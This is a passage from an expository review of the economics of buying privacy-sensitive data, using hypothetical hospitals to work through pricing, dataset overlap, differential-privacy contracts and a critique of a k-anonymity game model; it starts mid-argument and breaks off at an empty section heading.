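If only high-cost hospitals face a breach risk, the threshold rises by twice the expected loss. The risk raises those hospitals' costs and also increases the rent, because it widens the gap between the two costs. A benefit that only low-cost hospitals receive widens the same gap, so it makes the collector less willing to include high-cost hospitals.

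The last row matters for research that ends in a public result. If every hospital will be able to buy the liver test, Cedar benefits even if it refuses to share, so the benefit does not lower the reward it needs. A benefit lowers that reward only to the extent that Cedar would lose it by refusing.

Banning resale can save the collector money, because resale can raise an organisation's privacy cost above its benefit from sharing. In Sen, Wang and Ziani (2024), *Equilibria of Data Marketplaces with Privacy-Aware Sellers under Endogenous Privacy Costs*, people join a platform without payment if their benefit from it covers their expected privacy cost, which grows with the number of buyers who acquire their data. A hospital that gains 4 from sharing and loses 3 for each recipient would share with one company for free, but would want a payment of at least 2 if that company passed the file to another.

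Much of the cost of checking is fixed. *Deploying the REACHnet Multi-State EHR-Based Network for Disease Surveillance (MENDS) node* (Tumusiime, Rudov and colleagues, 2026) describes how a research network turned records from five health systems in Louisiana and Texas into a dataset for tracking chronic disease. Nearly five months passed between the first installation and the end of the second of four rounds of validation. In the third round, staff compared the data of 20 randomly chosen patients per disease with the source records. The technology vendor then spent only about 100 hours a year on maintenance.

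A fixed cost doesn't change which reward is best, but it can make the project unprofitable. If each dataset is worth 40 and the collector pays 20 for it, the collector earns 20 per hospital, so it needs four hospitals to recover a fixed cost of 70. This assumes that the fourth dataset is worth as much as the first.

### Datasets that overlap

Neighbouring hospitals often treat the same people. Tumusiime and colleagues found that, among nearby health systems in the network, roughly 30–60% of a smaller system's patients also appeared in the larger one's records, and 11–14% of the larger system's patients appeared in the smaller one's. The overlap was under 1% between two Texas systems that serve different regions. Distance seems to explain much of the variation. *Assessing the impact of privacy-preserving record linkage on record overlap*, which compared databases across a national American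 research network, found overlaps from 0% to 80%, with a median of 0%. The large overlaps were between databases from nearby hospitals, a shared health plan or a common organisation.

Suppose Birch and Cedar each offer 1,000 records, and half of Cedar's patients are also in Birch's file. Together the files cover 1,500 patients, so under Hu and colleagues' formula, adding Cedar's file to Birch's cuts the error by a third, instead of by half if no patients overlapped.

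To see how this affects the rewards, suppose either dataset is worth 40 alone and the two together are worth 65, so the second adds 25. Each hospital's cost is again 10 or 20, independent of the other's.

| Offer | Collector's expected profit |
|---|---|
| 20 to both | 25 |
| 10 to both | 26.25 |
| 20 to Birch, 10 to Cedar | 27.5 |

The unequal offer is the best of the three. The first dataset is worth more than the threshold of 30, so the collector pays enough to be sure of getting it. The second adds less than 30, so the collector buys it only if it turns out to be cheap. Cedar gets the lower offer even though its records are as good as Birch's.

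The collector can earn slightly more by making its purchases depend on both hospitals' costs. It asks each hospital for its cost and pays 12.5 to any hospital that reports 10. If both report 20, it picks one at random and pays it 20. A low-cost hospital that reported 20 would sell only if the other hospital also reported 20 and it won the random draw. That happens one time in four and yields a profit of 10, so the hospital would earn 2.5 on average, the same as if it reported its true cost. The collector's expected profit is 28.75.

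### Datasets that need each other

A second dataset can also be worth more than the first. *On Three-Layer Data Markets* (Fallah, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one platform's data contain no useful information for the buyer on their own, but explain the irrelevant part of another platform's data. Similarly, suppose Birch's blood values reflect both liver damage and a quirk of the laboratory's equipment. Cedar has no liver patients but uses the same laboratory, so its file shows the quirk. The collector can use Cedar's file, which is worthless on its own, to correct Birch's.

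One organisation's files can also fill gaps in another's. *Computing the Relative Value of Spatio-Temporal Data in Wholesale and Retail* (2020) describes two companies that operate at different hours. Their combined data reproduce the pattern of the whole day much more closely than either company's data alone. A collector who needs a representative sample has a similar problem. *Selling Privacy at Auction* (2010) points out that buying from the cheapest sellers won't produce one if the price people put on their privacy is related to what their data contain. If hospitals with many severe cases charge more, a collector who buys only from the cheaper hospitals gets a sample of mild cases.

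Suppose two hospitals' datasets are worth 70 together and nothing apart. Offering each hospital 20 brings in both and earns the collector 70 − 40 = 30. Offering each 10 brings in both a quarter of the time. Half the time just one accepts, and the collector pays 10 for a dataset it can't use, so its expected profit is 7.5. A clause that cancels both purchases unless both hospitals accept raises this to 12.5. If each dataset were instead worth 35 regardless of the other, the expected profit would be 30 with the higher reward and 25 with the lower one, so the collector would lose much less by choosing the lower reward.

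The risk that at least one hospital refuses grows with the number of hospitals. If a project needs files from ten hospitals and each accepts with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the collector gets all ten only 35% of the time.

### When two datasets cost less than one

When two datasets overlap, the second is worth less to the collector, but its owner may also ask a lower price. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) shows this for a platform that buys personal data from individuals, and *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) works through that paper's two-seller example.

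Each of the two sellers has a private characteristic, such as a health risk, with variance 1, and the correlation between the two characteristics is ρ. Each seller's data are their characteristic plus random noise, also with variance 1. The platform's uncertainty about a seller is the variance that remains once it has seen the data. Sellers dislike losing privacy, so each asks for *v* times the amount by which their own sale reduces the platform's uncertainty about them.

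If only one person sells, the platform's uncertainty about that person falls from 1 to ½, so the price is 0.5*v*. In the second case, both people sell and the squared correlation ρ² is 0.9.

1. The other person's data alone reduce the uncertainty about a seller to 1 − ρ²/2 = 0.55.
2. With the seller's own data as well, it falls to (2 − ρ²)/(4 − ρ²) = 0.355.
3. The seller's own decision therefore accounts for a drop of only 0.195, and the price is 0.195*v*.

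The platform pays 0.39*v* for both datasets, less than the 0.5*v* it would pay for one. In general, it pays *v*(2 − ρ²)²/(4 − ρ²) for both, which is below 0.5*v* when ρ² exceeds (7 − √17)/4, or about 0.72 (a correlation of about 0.85).

Each seller loses privacy worth 0.645*v* and receives 0.195*v*, so ends up 0.45*v* worse off than if nobody had sold. Refusing to sell would not help, because the other person's sale alone does 0.45*v* of damage.

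The low price also depends on what the sellers expect of each other. At 0.195*v*, a person who thinks the other will refuse should refuse too, since selling alone does 0.5*v* of damage. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that when the platform's prices allow more than one outcome, the platform gets the one it prefers. *The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2021) describes "divide and conquer" offers that do not need this assumption. In the two-seller example, the platform would pay the first person 0.5*v*, enough to make selling worthwhile whatever the other does, and then offer the second 0.195*v*. The total is 0.695*v*, so two datasets again cost more than one, but still less than two unrelated ones.

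### Does this hold for hospitals?

The result only partly applies to hospitals. The sellers in the example give up only privacy, but Cedar also has to prepare its file, which costs the same whether or not Birch has sold. With a preparation cost of *k* per dataset, one dataset costs 0.5*v* + *k* and two cost 0.39*v* + 2*k*. Two are cheaper than one only if *k* is less than 0.11*v*, about a fifth of what a lone seller asks for privacy.

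The only cost that can fall for Cedar is the cost of exposure. If Birch's records already reveal how doctors in the region treat liver disease, Cedar has less to hide from competitors. But Cedar would presumably still be liable for a leak of its own file, even if Birch's file contains the same patients.

Shared patients are also a poor guide to ρ². Two hospitals with no patients in common may have similar complication rates because they follow the same guidelines. When patients do overlap, a large system's file exposes a bigger share of a small neighbour's patients than the reverse, so a sale by the large system should lower the small one's price more than the reverse.

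Competition between hospitals can work like the loss of privacy in the two-seller example. In *The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets* (2026), an organisation's gain in accuracy can reduce its rivals' payoffs, so Birch's sale may hurt Cedar whether or not Cedar sells. The collector has to compensate Cedar only for the difference Cedar's own sale makes.

### The collector's gain and the social gain

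Uncompensated harm leads the collector to buy too much, because a purchase can be profitable for the collector and still do more harm than good. Suppose a dataset is worth 35 to the collector, costs a high-cost hospital 20 to share and does 18 of harm to patients whom nobody compensates. The collector pays 20 and gains 15, but the sale makes everyone together 3 worse off. Rents have the opposite effect and lead the collector to buy too little. If a harmless dataset is worth 24, the collector offers only 10 to limit rents. The hospital refuses because sharing still costs it 20, and a sale that would have created a gain of 4 falls through.

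In the two-seller example, the prices cause the second error. Acemoglu and colleagues assume the platform gains 1 for every unit of uncertainty it removes, so trade is socially useful only if *v* is below 1. With ρ² at 0.9 and *v* at 2, the platform gains 1.29 from the two datasets and pays 0.78, for a profit of 0.51. The sellers suffer 2.58 of damage, so they lose 1.80 after payment, and the platform and sellers together lose 1.29. The platform would keep buying until *v* reached 3.3. In Liang's version, the platform gains exactly what the sellers lose, so trade never creates a net gain.

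Bergemann and colleagues show that the collector can also fail to buy data that would be beneficial to share. In their model, an intermediary buys data from consumers and sells them to a producer, who uses them to set a personal price for each consumer. Consumers also see the pooled data and may learn about their own tastes. The intermediary's profit equals the total gain from sharing minus the *data externality*, which is the effect on each consumer of other consumers' sharing. The intermediary does not have to pay for this effect when it is harmful. It also cannot charge for a helpful effect, because a consumer who refuses to share still gets the others' data.

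The amounts depend on how much the data explain of the variation in consumers' willingness to pay. If all the data explain a share *G* of this variation, and the data explain a share *G*₋ when one consumer's are left out, the producer pays *G*/4 per consumer and the consumer receives ⅜(*G* − *G*₋). The intermediary makes a profit if *G*₋ is more than a third of *G*. The table shows the amounts per consumer in two extreme cases.

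| | Similar tastes, which consumers already know | Unrelated tastes, which a shared error hides from consumers |
|---|---|---|
| *G* | 1 | 1 |
| *G*₋ | 0.8 | 0 |
| Producer pays | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Consumer receives | 0.075 | 0.375 |
| Intermediary's profit | 0.175 | −0.125 |
| Effect on consumer before payment | −0.375 | 0.125 |
| Total gain | −0.125 | 0.375 |

In the first case, consumers learn nothing, and the producer charges more to those who would pay more. The intermediary profits because each consumer's data add little to what the others have revealed, and so are cheap to buy. In the second case, pooling the data exposes the shared error, so consumers learn their own preferences. This sharing would be worthwhile, but it doesn't happen because each consumer's data are essential for setting that consumer's price and are therefore expensive.

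If the intermediary buys anonymised data, the payment to each consumer shrinks towards zero as the number of consumers grows. The payment does not shrink towards zero if the data identify people, because each consumer still controls the information specific to them. A collector who deals with three hospitals is in a much smaller market than the one in which anonymised data cost almost nothing.

The people harmed may not be in the dataset. *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data* (Sun, 2026) considers a retailer that tells an insurer something about one customer. The insurer charges either 1 or 3, and it chooses 3 if it thinks a person has more than a 1/3 chance of valuing cover at 3. A woman who never dealt with the retailer resembles its customer. The insurer initially puts her chance at 5/16, just below 1/3, and quotes her 1. A quarter of the time, the retailer's disclosure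 raises that estimate to 3/8, and the insurer quotes her 3 instead. On average, she loses 3/16 and the insurer gains 1/32 on her.

Disclosure can also help someone whose estimate starts above one in three, because they may get the lower price when the retailer's message pushes the estimate down. The retailer's best disclosure policy is the same in either case, because the retailer neither pays for the harm nor earns anything from the help. The effect disappears if insurers compete so strongly that their prices no longer depend on such estimates.

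Sun finds that a right of consent does better than either a ban on disclosure or no rule at all. Under this right, a person whose price would change could forbid the insurer to use someone else's record to set that price. In Birch's sale, the right would extend to people who have never been Birch's patients.

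## How do contracts set a price on privacy protection?

In the deals described so far, the collector either received a hospital's records or did not, but a contract can also set how much the records may reveal. A hospital that won't share exact figures may agree to share them with random noise added, and the collector pays more for less noise. The collector is then paying for an amount of privacy loss, usually measured by ε.

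*Selling Privacy at Auction*, by Ghosh and Roth, treats the purchase of private data as an auction. The accuracy an analyst wants determines how many people's data to use and how much privacy each person loses, measured by ε. The analyst then buys from the people who ask for the least. Suppose the analyst needs three sellers and five people ask for 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The analyst buys from the first three and pays each of them 4, the lowest losing bid. Nobody gains by exaggerating, because a winner's own bid does not affect their payment. All three sellers lose the same amount of privacy, although the first minds much less than the third. Menus of contracts can instead give each seller a different level of protection.

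### Paying by the level of anonymisation

*Privacy or utility in data collection?* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) models an early menu of this kind, using anonymisation instead of ε. The collector does not know each owner's type, meaning how much the owner cares about privacy. Each contract pairs a level of protection with a payment. Stronger protection brings a lower payment because it makes the data less useful. The collector wants profitable data that meet a required level of usefulness. When it needs a lot of data, it should get as much as possible from the owners who care least about privacy.

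Xu and colleagues also find that the collector should protect owners more when it requires more useful data, even though anonymisation reduces usefulness. This may be because well-protected owners accept lower prices, so the collector can afford more data.

Khalili, Zhang and Liu (2021), in *Designing Contracts for Trading Private and Heterogeneous Data*, object that this model contains no procedure that guarantees the protection it sells. (Eldosouky and colleagues, who also write contracts on an anonymisation level, add attackers to the problem.)

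Contracts can also charge people for privacy instead of paying them to share data. Ratliff, Barreto and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of Risk on Privacy Contracts for Demand-Side Management*, consider an electricity company that charges households for privacy settings on their smart meters. Households that value privacy highly get the protection they would get if the company knew their preferences, and the others get less. A risk of breaches always raises the first group's protection, but it raises the second group's only if the first group is small enough. If a breach costs privacy-conscious households 100 and the others 40, the first group must be less than 40% of all households. When it is larger, the company reduces the privacy of the cheaper setting further to make it less attractive to privacy-conscious households.

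### Spending a fixed budget on accuracy

When the contract specifies ε, the collector can calculate how each payment affects its error. *REAP* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2017) does this for a collector that averages readings from mobile phones whose owners do not trust it. Each owner adds Laplace noise, centred on zero, to a reading before sending it. The variance of this noise is proportional to 1/ε², so halving one owner's ε quadruples the variance of their noise. The error of the average therefore grows with the sum of 1/ε² over all owners.

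A participant's type, θ, is its cost per unit of privacy loss. A contract pairs a privacy loss ε with a payment *p*, so the participant's profit is *p* − θε. The collector has a fixed budget and wants to minimise error.

Suppose ten hospitals each contribute one reading. Five have a θ of 1, five have a θ of 2, and the budget is 10. Raising a hospital's ε lowers its 1/ε² at a rate of 2/ε³, so the collector gets the smallest total of 1/ε² from the budget by setting each ε in proportion to one over the cube root of its price per unit. That price is θ if the collector knows the hospitals' types and the virtual cost if it doesn't. As in the example of Birch's archive, the virtual cost is 1 for the less sensitive hospitals and 3 for the others.

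| | ε if θ = 1 | ε if θ = 2 | Payment if θ = 1 | Payment if θ = 2 | Sum of 1/ε² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collector knows the types | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 21.7 |
| Collector does not know them | 0.65 | 0.45 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 36.5 |

The collector spends 10 in both cases, but the typical error, which grows with the square root of the last column, is 30% larger when it does not know the hospitals' types. A sensitive hospital gets more than the others if the collector knows its type and less if the collector does not, because the less sensitive hospitals then earn 0.45 each in rent.

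Unlike in the previous section, this collector cannot leave out an expensive hospital. The average gives every reading the same weight, so the noise from a hospital with an ε close to zero would dominate the result.

The contract is also hard to enforce. A participant can agree to an ε of 0.65, secretly add enough noise to lower it to 0.3, and keep the payment while losing less privacy. Zhang and colleagues rely on a trusted phone app to add the agreed noise. A hospital would need something similar, such as software that an outside auditor controls.

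### Different protection for different sellers

If a trusted broker collects exact figures and adds noise only to the total, every contributor gets the same protection, because the same noise hides all their figures. Khalili and colleagues show how the broker can vary the protection by pulling some figures towards the middle of their range before adding them up.

Suppose Birch and Cedar each report a number between 0 and 1, and the buyer wants the sum with a mean squared error of at most ¼. A unit of privacy loss costs Birch 1 and Cedar 2. The broker shrinks Cedar's figure to a third of its range, so that 0 becomes ⅓ and 1 becomes ⅔. Cedar's figure can now change the total by only ⅓, so the same amount of noise leaves Cedar with a third of the privacy loss. But shrinking the figure also biases the total by up to ⅓, so the broker has to add less noise to stay within the permitted error, which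 raises Birch's privacy loss.

In this model, a seller's type is their cost per unit of privacy loss, the contract term is ε, and the buyer wants a given accuracy for the smallest payment. Khalili and colleagues calculate the figures for known costs. The last column shows what their formulas give for a broker who knows only that no seller's cost exceeds 2.

| Method | Birch's ε | Cedar's ε | Total payment, known costs | Total payment, hidden costs |
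|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 2.83 | 2.83 | 8.49 | 11.31 |
| Shrinking both figures equally | 2.45 | 2.45 | 7.35 | 9.80 |
| Shrinking only Cedar's figure | 3.79 | 1.26 | 6.32 | 9.80 |

With known costs, shifting the privacy loss from Cedar to Birch saves the buyer about 1 compared with equal shrinking. If costs are hidden, the shift saves nothing in this example, because Birch could have claimed a cost of 2 and the buyer must therefore pay it 3.47 above its true cost. If both sellers had a cost of 1, the buyer would still gain, because tailored protection would cost 7.75 in total while equal shrinking would remain at 9.80.

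Khalili and colleagues conclude that their method lowers both the buyer's payment and the sellers' privacy loss, but Birch loses more privacy in the last row than with noise alone. They also report a simulation in which noise alone becomes the cheaper method when sellers' costs range from 0 to 1 instead of from 0 to 10. This is impossible under their own formulas, because every payment is proportional to the highest possible cost. The change divides all payments by ten, so the same method remains cheaper.

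The example also shows that two sellers are too few to provide both good accuracy and strong privacy. The buyer's typical error is 0.5 on a total between 0 and 2, yet Birch's ε of 3.79 still allows some results to be 44 times as likely under one value of its figure as under another. Differential privacy becomes useful when many people's data go into one result.

### What the payment consists of

A hospital may want the result of the study it contributes to. Fallah, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal and Differentially Private Data Acquisition*, include this benefit in the payment. Each participant has one data point, which equals the quantity of interest plus a random deviation with variance VAR. The type is again the cost of a unit of privacy loss, here called *c*, and the contract sets ε and a payment. The collector minimises the sum of its mean squared error (MSE) and all the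 payments, with no fixed budget or accuracy target.

A participant receives the collector's estimate, and its error costs the participant MSE. Someone who refuses has only their own data point, with an error of VAR. In the cheapest scheme that keeps everyone honest and willing to take part, the payment to a participant with sensitivity *c* is

*t*(*c*) = *c* × ε(*c*) + ∫ ε(*z*) d*z* − (VAR − MSE),

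with the integral taken from *c* up to the highest possible sensitivity. Each ε and the MSE are averages over what the others might report.

The first term reimburses the participant for its privacy loss. The second is the information rent, which has the same form as the rent for delivering records, except that privacy loss replaces detail. The third term deducts what the participant gains from a better estimate.

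Suppose 35 hospitals have sensitivities spread evenly between 1 and 2. The collector plans a privacy loss that falls linearly from 0.3 for the least sensitive hospital to 0.1 for the most sensitive. If VAR is 0.25, the estimate has an MSE of about 0.05, and the deduction is 0.2.

| Sensitivity | ε | Privacy cost | Rent | Deduction | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
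| 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.075 | 0.2 | 0.175 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The most sensitive hospital shares without payment, because the estimate's value to it exactly offsets its privacy loss. The least sensitive hospital gains 0.2 overall. If it claimed a sensitivity of 1.5, it would receive a payment of 0.175, lose 0.2 in privacy and gain 0.2 from the estimate, for an overall gain of only 0.175.

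The deduction can exceed the other two terms. If a hospital is so sensitive about privacy that the collector does not use its data, the hospital has no privacy cost and no rent, so the formula makes it pay for the estimate. Fallah and colleagues define payments as zero or more, but their formula does not ensure this. The deduction can also be negative, which increases the payment. In their illustration with two participants, VAR is 0.25, but the noise raises the error of the best estimate above 0.5, even when the collector adds the noise itself. The formula then compensates both participants for receiving an estimate worse than their own data, though in practice they could ignore it.

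If the collector publishes the estimate, people who refuse to take part also benefit, and the collector has to pay more. Fallah and colleagues show that the best privacy levels stay the same.

The deduction also makes the collector care more about accuracy. A smaller error benefits the collector directly and reduces what it owes each of the *n* participants, so the collector counts the error *n* + 1 times when choosing the privacy levels.

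### Why privacy loss must fall as sensitivity rises

The reason is the same as for deliveries of detail, which could not rise with cost. If the collector planned an ε of 0.1 for a hospital with sensitivity 1 and 0.3 for one with sensitivity 2, it would have to pay the sensitive hospital at least 0.4 extra for the larger loss. That is twice what the same change costs the other hospital, which would switch too. (Any effect on the estimate's accuracy is worth the same to both.)

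In the best menu, ε falls as the virtual cost rises and is zero above a threshold. This collector, unlike the one in *REAP*, can weight each participant's data differently, so it can drop expensive participants without ruining the average.

A collector can also buy too much privacy loss from people who charge little for it. Fallah and colleagues describe a case with 10,000 people, of whom 9,900 would accept a privacy loss (ε) of 0.01 and 100 would accept 1. If the collector uses all the privacy loss on offer, the 100 get half the total weight, and the estimate depends heavily on their individual deviations. When the variance of the data is 0.25, the mean squared error is about three times what it would be if the collector weighted everyone equally and gave them all an ε of 0.01, which protects the 100 far more than they asked.

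### Who adds the noise?

Under *central* differential privacy, participants send exact data and the collector adds noise to the result. Under *local* differential privacy, each participant adds noise to its data before sending it.

The collector does at least as well under the central arrangement. Any scheme that meets the local guarantee also meets the central one with the same privacy losses, so a collector with exact data could use the same scheme and make the same payments. It can usually do better because it adds noise only once. If *n* participants have equal weights and the same ε, the noise in the average has a variance of 2/(*n*ε)² under the central arrangement and 2/(*n*ε²) under the local one, which is *n* times as large.

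Hospitals also have an option between the two, in which each adds noise to its own patients' average. Suppose three hospitals, Ash, Birch and Cedar, each have 1,000 patients, with no patients in common, and the collector wants to know the proportion who had a complication. Each patient must have an ε of 0.1.

| Who adds the noise | Typical error from the noise |
|---|---|
| The collector, to the overall average | 0.5 percentage points |
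| Each hospital, to its own average | 0.8 percentage points |
| Each patient, to their own record | 26 percentage points |

If patients trust their hospital, keeping exact records from the collector reduces accuracy only slightly, but it limits the collector to questions that the hospitals agree to answer.

The local arrangement can leave a participant with a smaller privacy loss than the central one. Fallah and colleagues describe a large group in which one person is slightly more sensitive than the rest. In a certain range, the local arrangement leaves out that person's data while the central arrangement still uses it. Dropping someone from a central estimate shifts weight to the others, which increases their privacy losses and so their payments. Under the local arrangement, each participant's privacy loss depends only on the noise in their own data, so dropping someone does not increase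 the others' losses.

In the central case, participants must trust the collector to add the promised noise and not to use the exact data for anything else. In the local case, participants add the noise themselves, so the collector must trust them not to add too much.

### When the price reveals the data

Fallah and colleagues assume that how much people care about privacy is unrelated to what their data contain. Ghosh and Roth prove that if privacy costs can instead depend on the data and have no upper limit, no scheme can produce a useful estimate while keeping reports honest and leaving nobody worse off.

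A reported cost can itself disclose private information. Suppose hospitals with many complications mind exposure more. If Cedar asks for three times as much as Birch, anyone who sees the two prices learns something about Cedar's complications before it has shared any data. Noise in the complication rate does not hide this. To prevent the leak, the scheme would have to ignore what hospitals ask for, but then it could not pay more to those with higher costs. No flat payment is enough for everyone unless those costs have a limit.

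Nissim, Vadhan and Xiao (2014), in *Redrawing the Boundaries on Purchasing Data from Privacy-Sensitive Individuals*, extend the impossibility result to many other ways of measuring privacy costs. They also show how to avoid it when the direction of the link between people's data and their privacy costs is known, for example when people with a disease care more about privacy than people without it. Their scheme does not ensure honest reports from people with extremely high privacy costs, but it remains accurate if there are few of them.

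How much a hospital stands to lose by sharing its records probably depends on what they contain. A high complication rate would hurt its reputation more than a low one, and a hospital with rare cases has more reason to fear that someone will identify its patients. Hospitals also know roughly what their records show before they name a price. Fallah and colleagues defend their assumption that there is no such link with the example of Hu-manity.co, which pays people for their medical information. These people may know how much they value privacy before they learn their results. Fallah and colleagues accept that the assumption may fail for financial data, which would leave the collector with a biased sample.

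The strict impossibility probably does not apply to hospitals, because a hospital's loss from exposure has an upper limit. But if that limit is high, the collector must either pay every hospital a great deal or lose the ones with the worst results.

### When the seller is an organisation

These models assume that the seller is the person whose privacy is at stake, but the records Birch shares are about its patients, who are not party to the contract. The price depends on Birch's sensitivity to privacy loss rather than the patients', and Birch also receives the extra payment for keeping that sensitivity secret. A patient who wants ten times as much protection as Birch negotiated cannot choose a contract that provides it.

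A contract that specifies only a value for ε also doesn't establish whether it protects individual patients or the hospital as a whole. Khalili and colleagues note that privacy losses add up when two datasets differ in several people's data. If each of Birch's 1,000 patients has an ε of 0.01, the limit for the whole hospital is 10, which is too weak to hide its overall complication rate. To give the hospital an ε of 0.01, Birch would have to add 1,000 times as much noise, which would also protect the patients but make Birch's figure useless on its own.

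The models also assume that the data are truthful. Fallah and colleagues let participants lie about their sensitivity but not about their data, reasoning that the collector gathers the data itself or can verify them. In Khalili and colleagues' model, sellers give the broker their actual data. But a hospital compiles its own file, and the collector may have no other source to compare it with. Noise also makes the data harder to check. If a hospital reports a figure with an ε of 0.1, no possible report is more than about 1.1 times as likely under one true value as under another. A single report therefore reveals almost nothing about whether the original figure was genuine, so someone has to check the data before the hospital adds the noise.

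## Does the published model of anonymised sharing under attack hold up?

A collector can check k-anonymity more easily than added noise, because it only has to count the records in the delivered file that look the same. In the model by Eldosouky and colleagues, organisations choose *k*, the collector sets the rewards, and an attacker decides whether to try to identify people in the collector's data.

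The model developed in stages. *Every Anonymization Begins with k*, by Kotra, Eldosouky and Sengupta, studied organisations and an attacker without any contracts. Kotra's *A Game Theoretic Approach Applied in k- Anonymization for Preserving Privacy* (2020) added a collector that designs rewards. The equations below come from the 2021 version of the full model. Eldosouky and colleagues published the full model in *IEEE Access* in 2022, and a fault in the 2021 equations affects the published version only if the equations stayed the same.

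### The organisations and the attacker

An organisation that shares its data at level *k* has the payoff

*u* = *r*(*k*) × (1 − *b*) − *c*(*k*) + *T*(*k*),

where *r* is the reward, *b* the probability of a breach, *c* the cost of anonymising and *T* a benefit from trusting the collector. A breach costs the organisation its reward and nothing else, so the model leaves out liability and lost patients.

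The cost is *c*(*k*) = 2*k* × log|*V*|, where |*V*| is the number of different groups into which the records fall. Eldosouky and colleagues derive this from anonymisation's computing time, though for a hospital staff time probably matters more. Trust is *T*(*k*) = γ*k*, which grows with *k* because an organisation worries less about a leak when the data reveal less. Both terms are proportional to *k*, so the *net cost*, the cost minus the trust benefit, is *mk*, with *m* = 2 log|*V*| − γ, and most of what follows depends on it.

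An attack on one organisation's data succeeds with probability *p*/(α*k* + 1), where *p* depends on the kind of attack and α measures the security of the data. Eldosouky and colleagues take this formula from a model of security spending and put *k* in the place of the money spent. When two organisations share with the same collector, an attacker can link their files, so a breach of either counts against both:

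*b* = 1 − (1 − *p*/(α*k*₁ + 1)) × (1 − *p*/(α*k*₂ + 1)).

The attacker earns *b* times the value of the identified data, minus the cost of the attack. It can use background knowledge, exploit homogeneity or not attack. The next table applies the formula to the paper's simulation settings, where α is 0.9. The value of *p* is 0.5 for the background-knowledge attack. For the homogeneity attack, *p* is 0.6 if both organisations use the same *k* and 0.2 otherwise.

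| Probability of a breach | Both use *k* = 3 | One uses 3, the other 7 | Both use *k* = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background-knowledge attack | 25.2% | 19.4% | 13.2% |
| Homogeneity attack | 29.8% | 8.0% | 15.8% |

Eldosouky and colleagues say the homogeneity attack does better against matching levels of anonymisation because files with a similar structure make records easier to identify. That reading is questionable, because the attack normally works when patients who look alike also share a diagnosis, as the liver cancer patients in the earlier four-row table did. Another hospital's choice of *k* does not affect whether they do.

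*A Game Theoretic Framework for Analyzing Re-Identification Risk* also assumes that nobody tries to identify records unless the gain exceeds the cost. The possible attacker in that paper is the recipient of the data, whereas in Eldosouky and colleagues' model the collector is honest and an outsider attacks it.

### The collector's reward rule

The collector values an organisation's data at *v* before anonymisation. An organisation's type is θ = 1/*k*, and the collector's payoff is the sum of θ(*v* − *r*) over all organisations. The participation constraint for organisation *i* is

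θᵢ*r*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ + *T*ᵢ ≥ 0,

and incentive compatibility requires, for every other organisation *j*,

θᵢ*r*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ + *T*ᵢ ≥ θᵢ*r*ⱼ − *c*ⱼ + *T*ⱼ.

In these constraints *r* is a headline figure. An organisation that uses *k* = 7 receives only a seventh of it.

Eldosouky and colleagues simplify the problem by adding the two incentive constraints for a pair of organisations. The costs and trust terms cancel, which leaves (θ₁ − θ₂)*r*₁ ≥ (θ₁ − θ₂)*r*₂. The organisation with the lower *k* must therefore get a headline reward at least as high as the other's. They say this ordering is equivalent to incentive compatibility, and they replace the original constraints with it to solve the problem.

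For two organisations with equally valuable data, one at a low level *k*_L and one at a high level *k*_H, the resulting rule is:

- the reward for *k*_H is its net cost divided by θ_H;
- the reward for *k*_L is its net cost divided by θ_L, or the reward for *k*_H if that is higher.

The organisation at *k*_H just breaks even, so Eldosouky and colleagues worry that it may not bother to share. They propose long-term contracts with a guaranteed minimum.

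### What the simulation found

In the simulation, two organisations each choose between *k* = 3 and *k* = 7, and the data are worth between 10 and 100 to both the collector and the attacker. The percentages show how often each side makes a given choice when it randomises.

| Value of the data | Attacker | Organisations that use *k* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stays out | 0% |
| 20 | Stays out | 100% |
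| 30 | Background 33%, homogeneity 67% | 36% |
| 40 | Background 89%, homogeneity 11% | 26% |
| 50 | Background 96%, homogeneity 4% | 69% |
| 100 | Background 73%, homogeneity 27% | 75% |

Eldosouky and colleagues set the rewards in this simulation at 0.9 of the data's value for *k* = 3 and 0.8 for *k* = 7, rather than deriving them from the rule. These values respect the ordering but are not based on anyone's costs. The simulation therefore tests the game between organisations and attacker, but not the contracts.

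The organisations randomise because no fixed pair of choices is stable. Take data worth 100. If both use *k* = 3, the attacker prefers the homogeneity attack, and each organisation expects to keep 70% of its reward of 90, or 63. By moving to *k* = 7, one of them could keep 92% of 80, or 74. But once the levels differ, the background-knowledge attack works better. The organisation at *k* = 7 then keeps 81% of 80, or 64, and could get 67 by moving back. (Net costs are too small here to change either comparison.)

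In equilibrium, an organisation gets the same payoff from either level. The 75% is the share that makes the two attacks equally profitable for the attacker, so it is weak evidence of how much protection organisations want.

The pattern does not carry over to the earlier model either. Kotra and colleagues let organisations choose between *k* = 4 and *k* = 7. Once attacks began, the organisations picked the higher level about 80% of the time, and slightly more often as the data became more valuable. The two simulations differ in their rewards, costs and attack probabilities, so neither supports a general claim about whether valuable data get more or less anonymisation.

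Some of the earlier results cannot be equilibria. For data values of 22 to 25, Kotra and colleagues report that the attacker always uses background knowledge and that organisations randomise between two levels of *k*. Organisations would randomise in equilibrium only if both levels gave them the same payoff. When the attack is fixed, raising the value of the data favours *k* = 4, so the payoffs can be equal at no more than one of those four values.

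The later simulation has a similar problem at the point where attacks begin. When the data are worth 20, both organisations use *k* = 3, so a homogeneity attack would succeed 29.8% of the time and gain the attacker 6.0 on average. Since the attacker stays out, the attack must cost at least 6.0. When the data are worth 30, the homogeneity attack would succeed 14.0% of the time under the reported mix of levels, and the background-knowledge attack 17.7%, for average gains of 4.2 and 5.3. The model assumes the background-knowledge attack costs more, so both attacks would lose money and the attacker should still stay out. The results for data worth 50 or more do not have this problem.

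The printed equation for the organisations' mix is also wrong. It counts the cost of each attack four times, although the attacker incurs it once, and it uses a single success probability for the homogeneity attack where the model has two. The reported figures probably do not come from this equation alone, because Eldosouky and colleagues used a numerical solver where the equation had no valid solution.

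### Testing the reward rule

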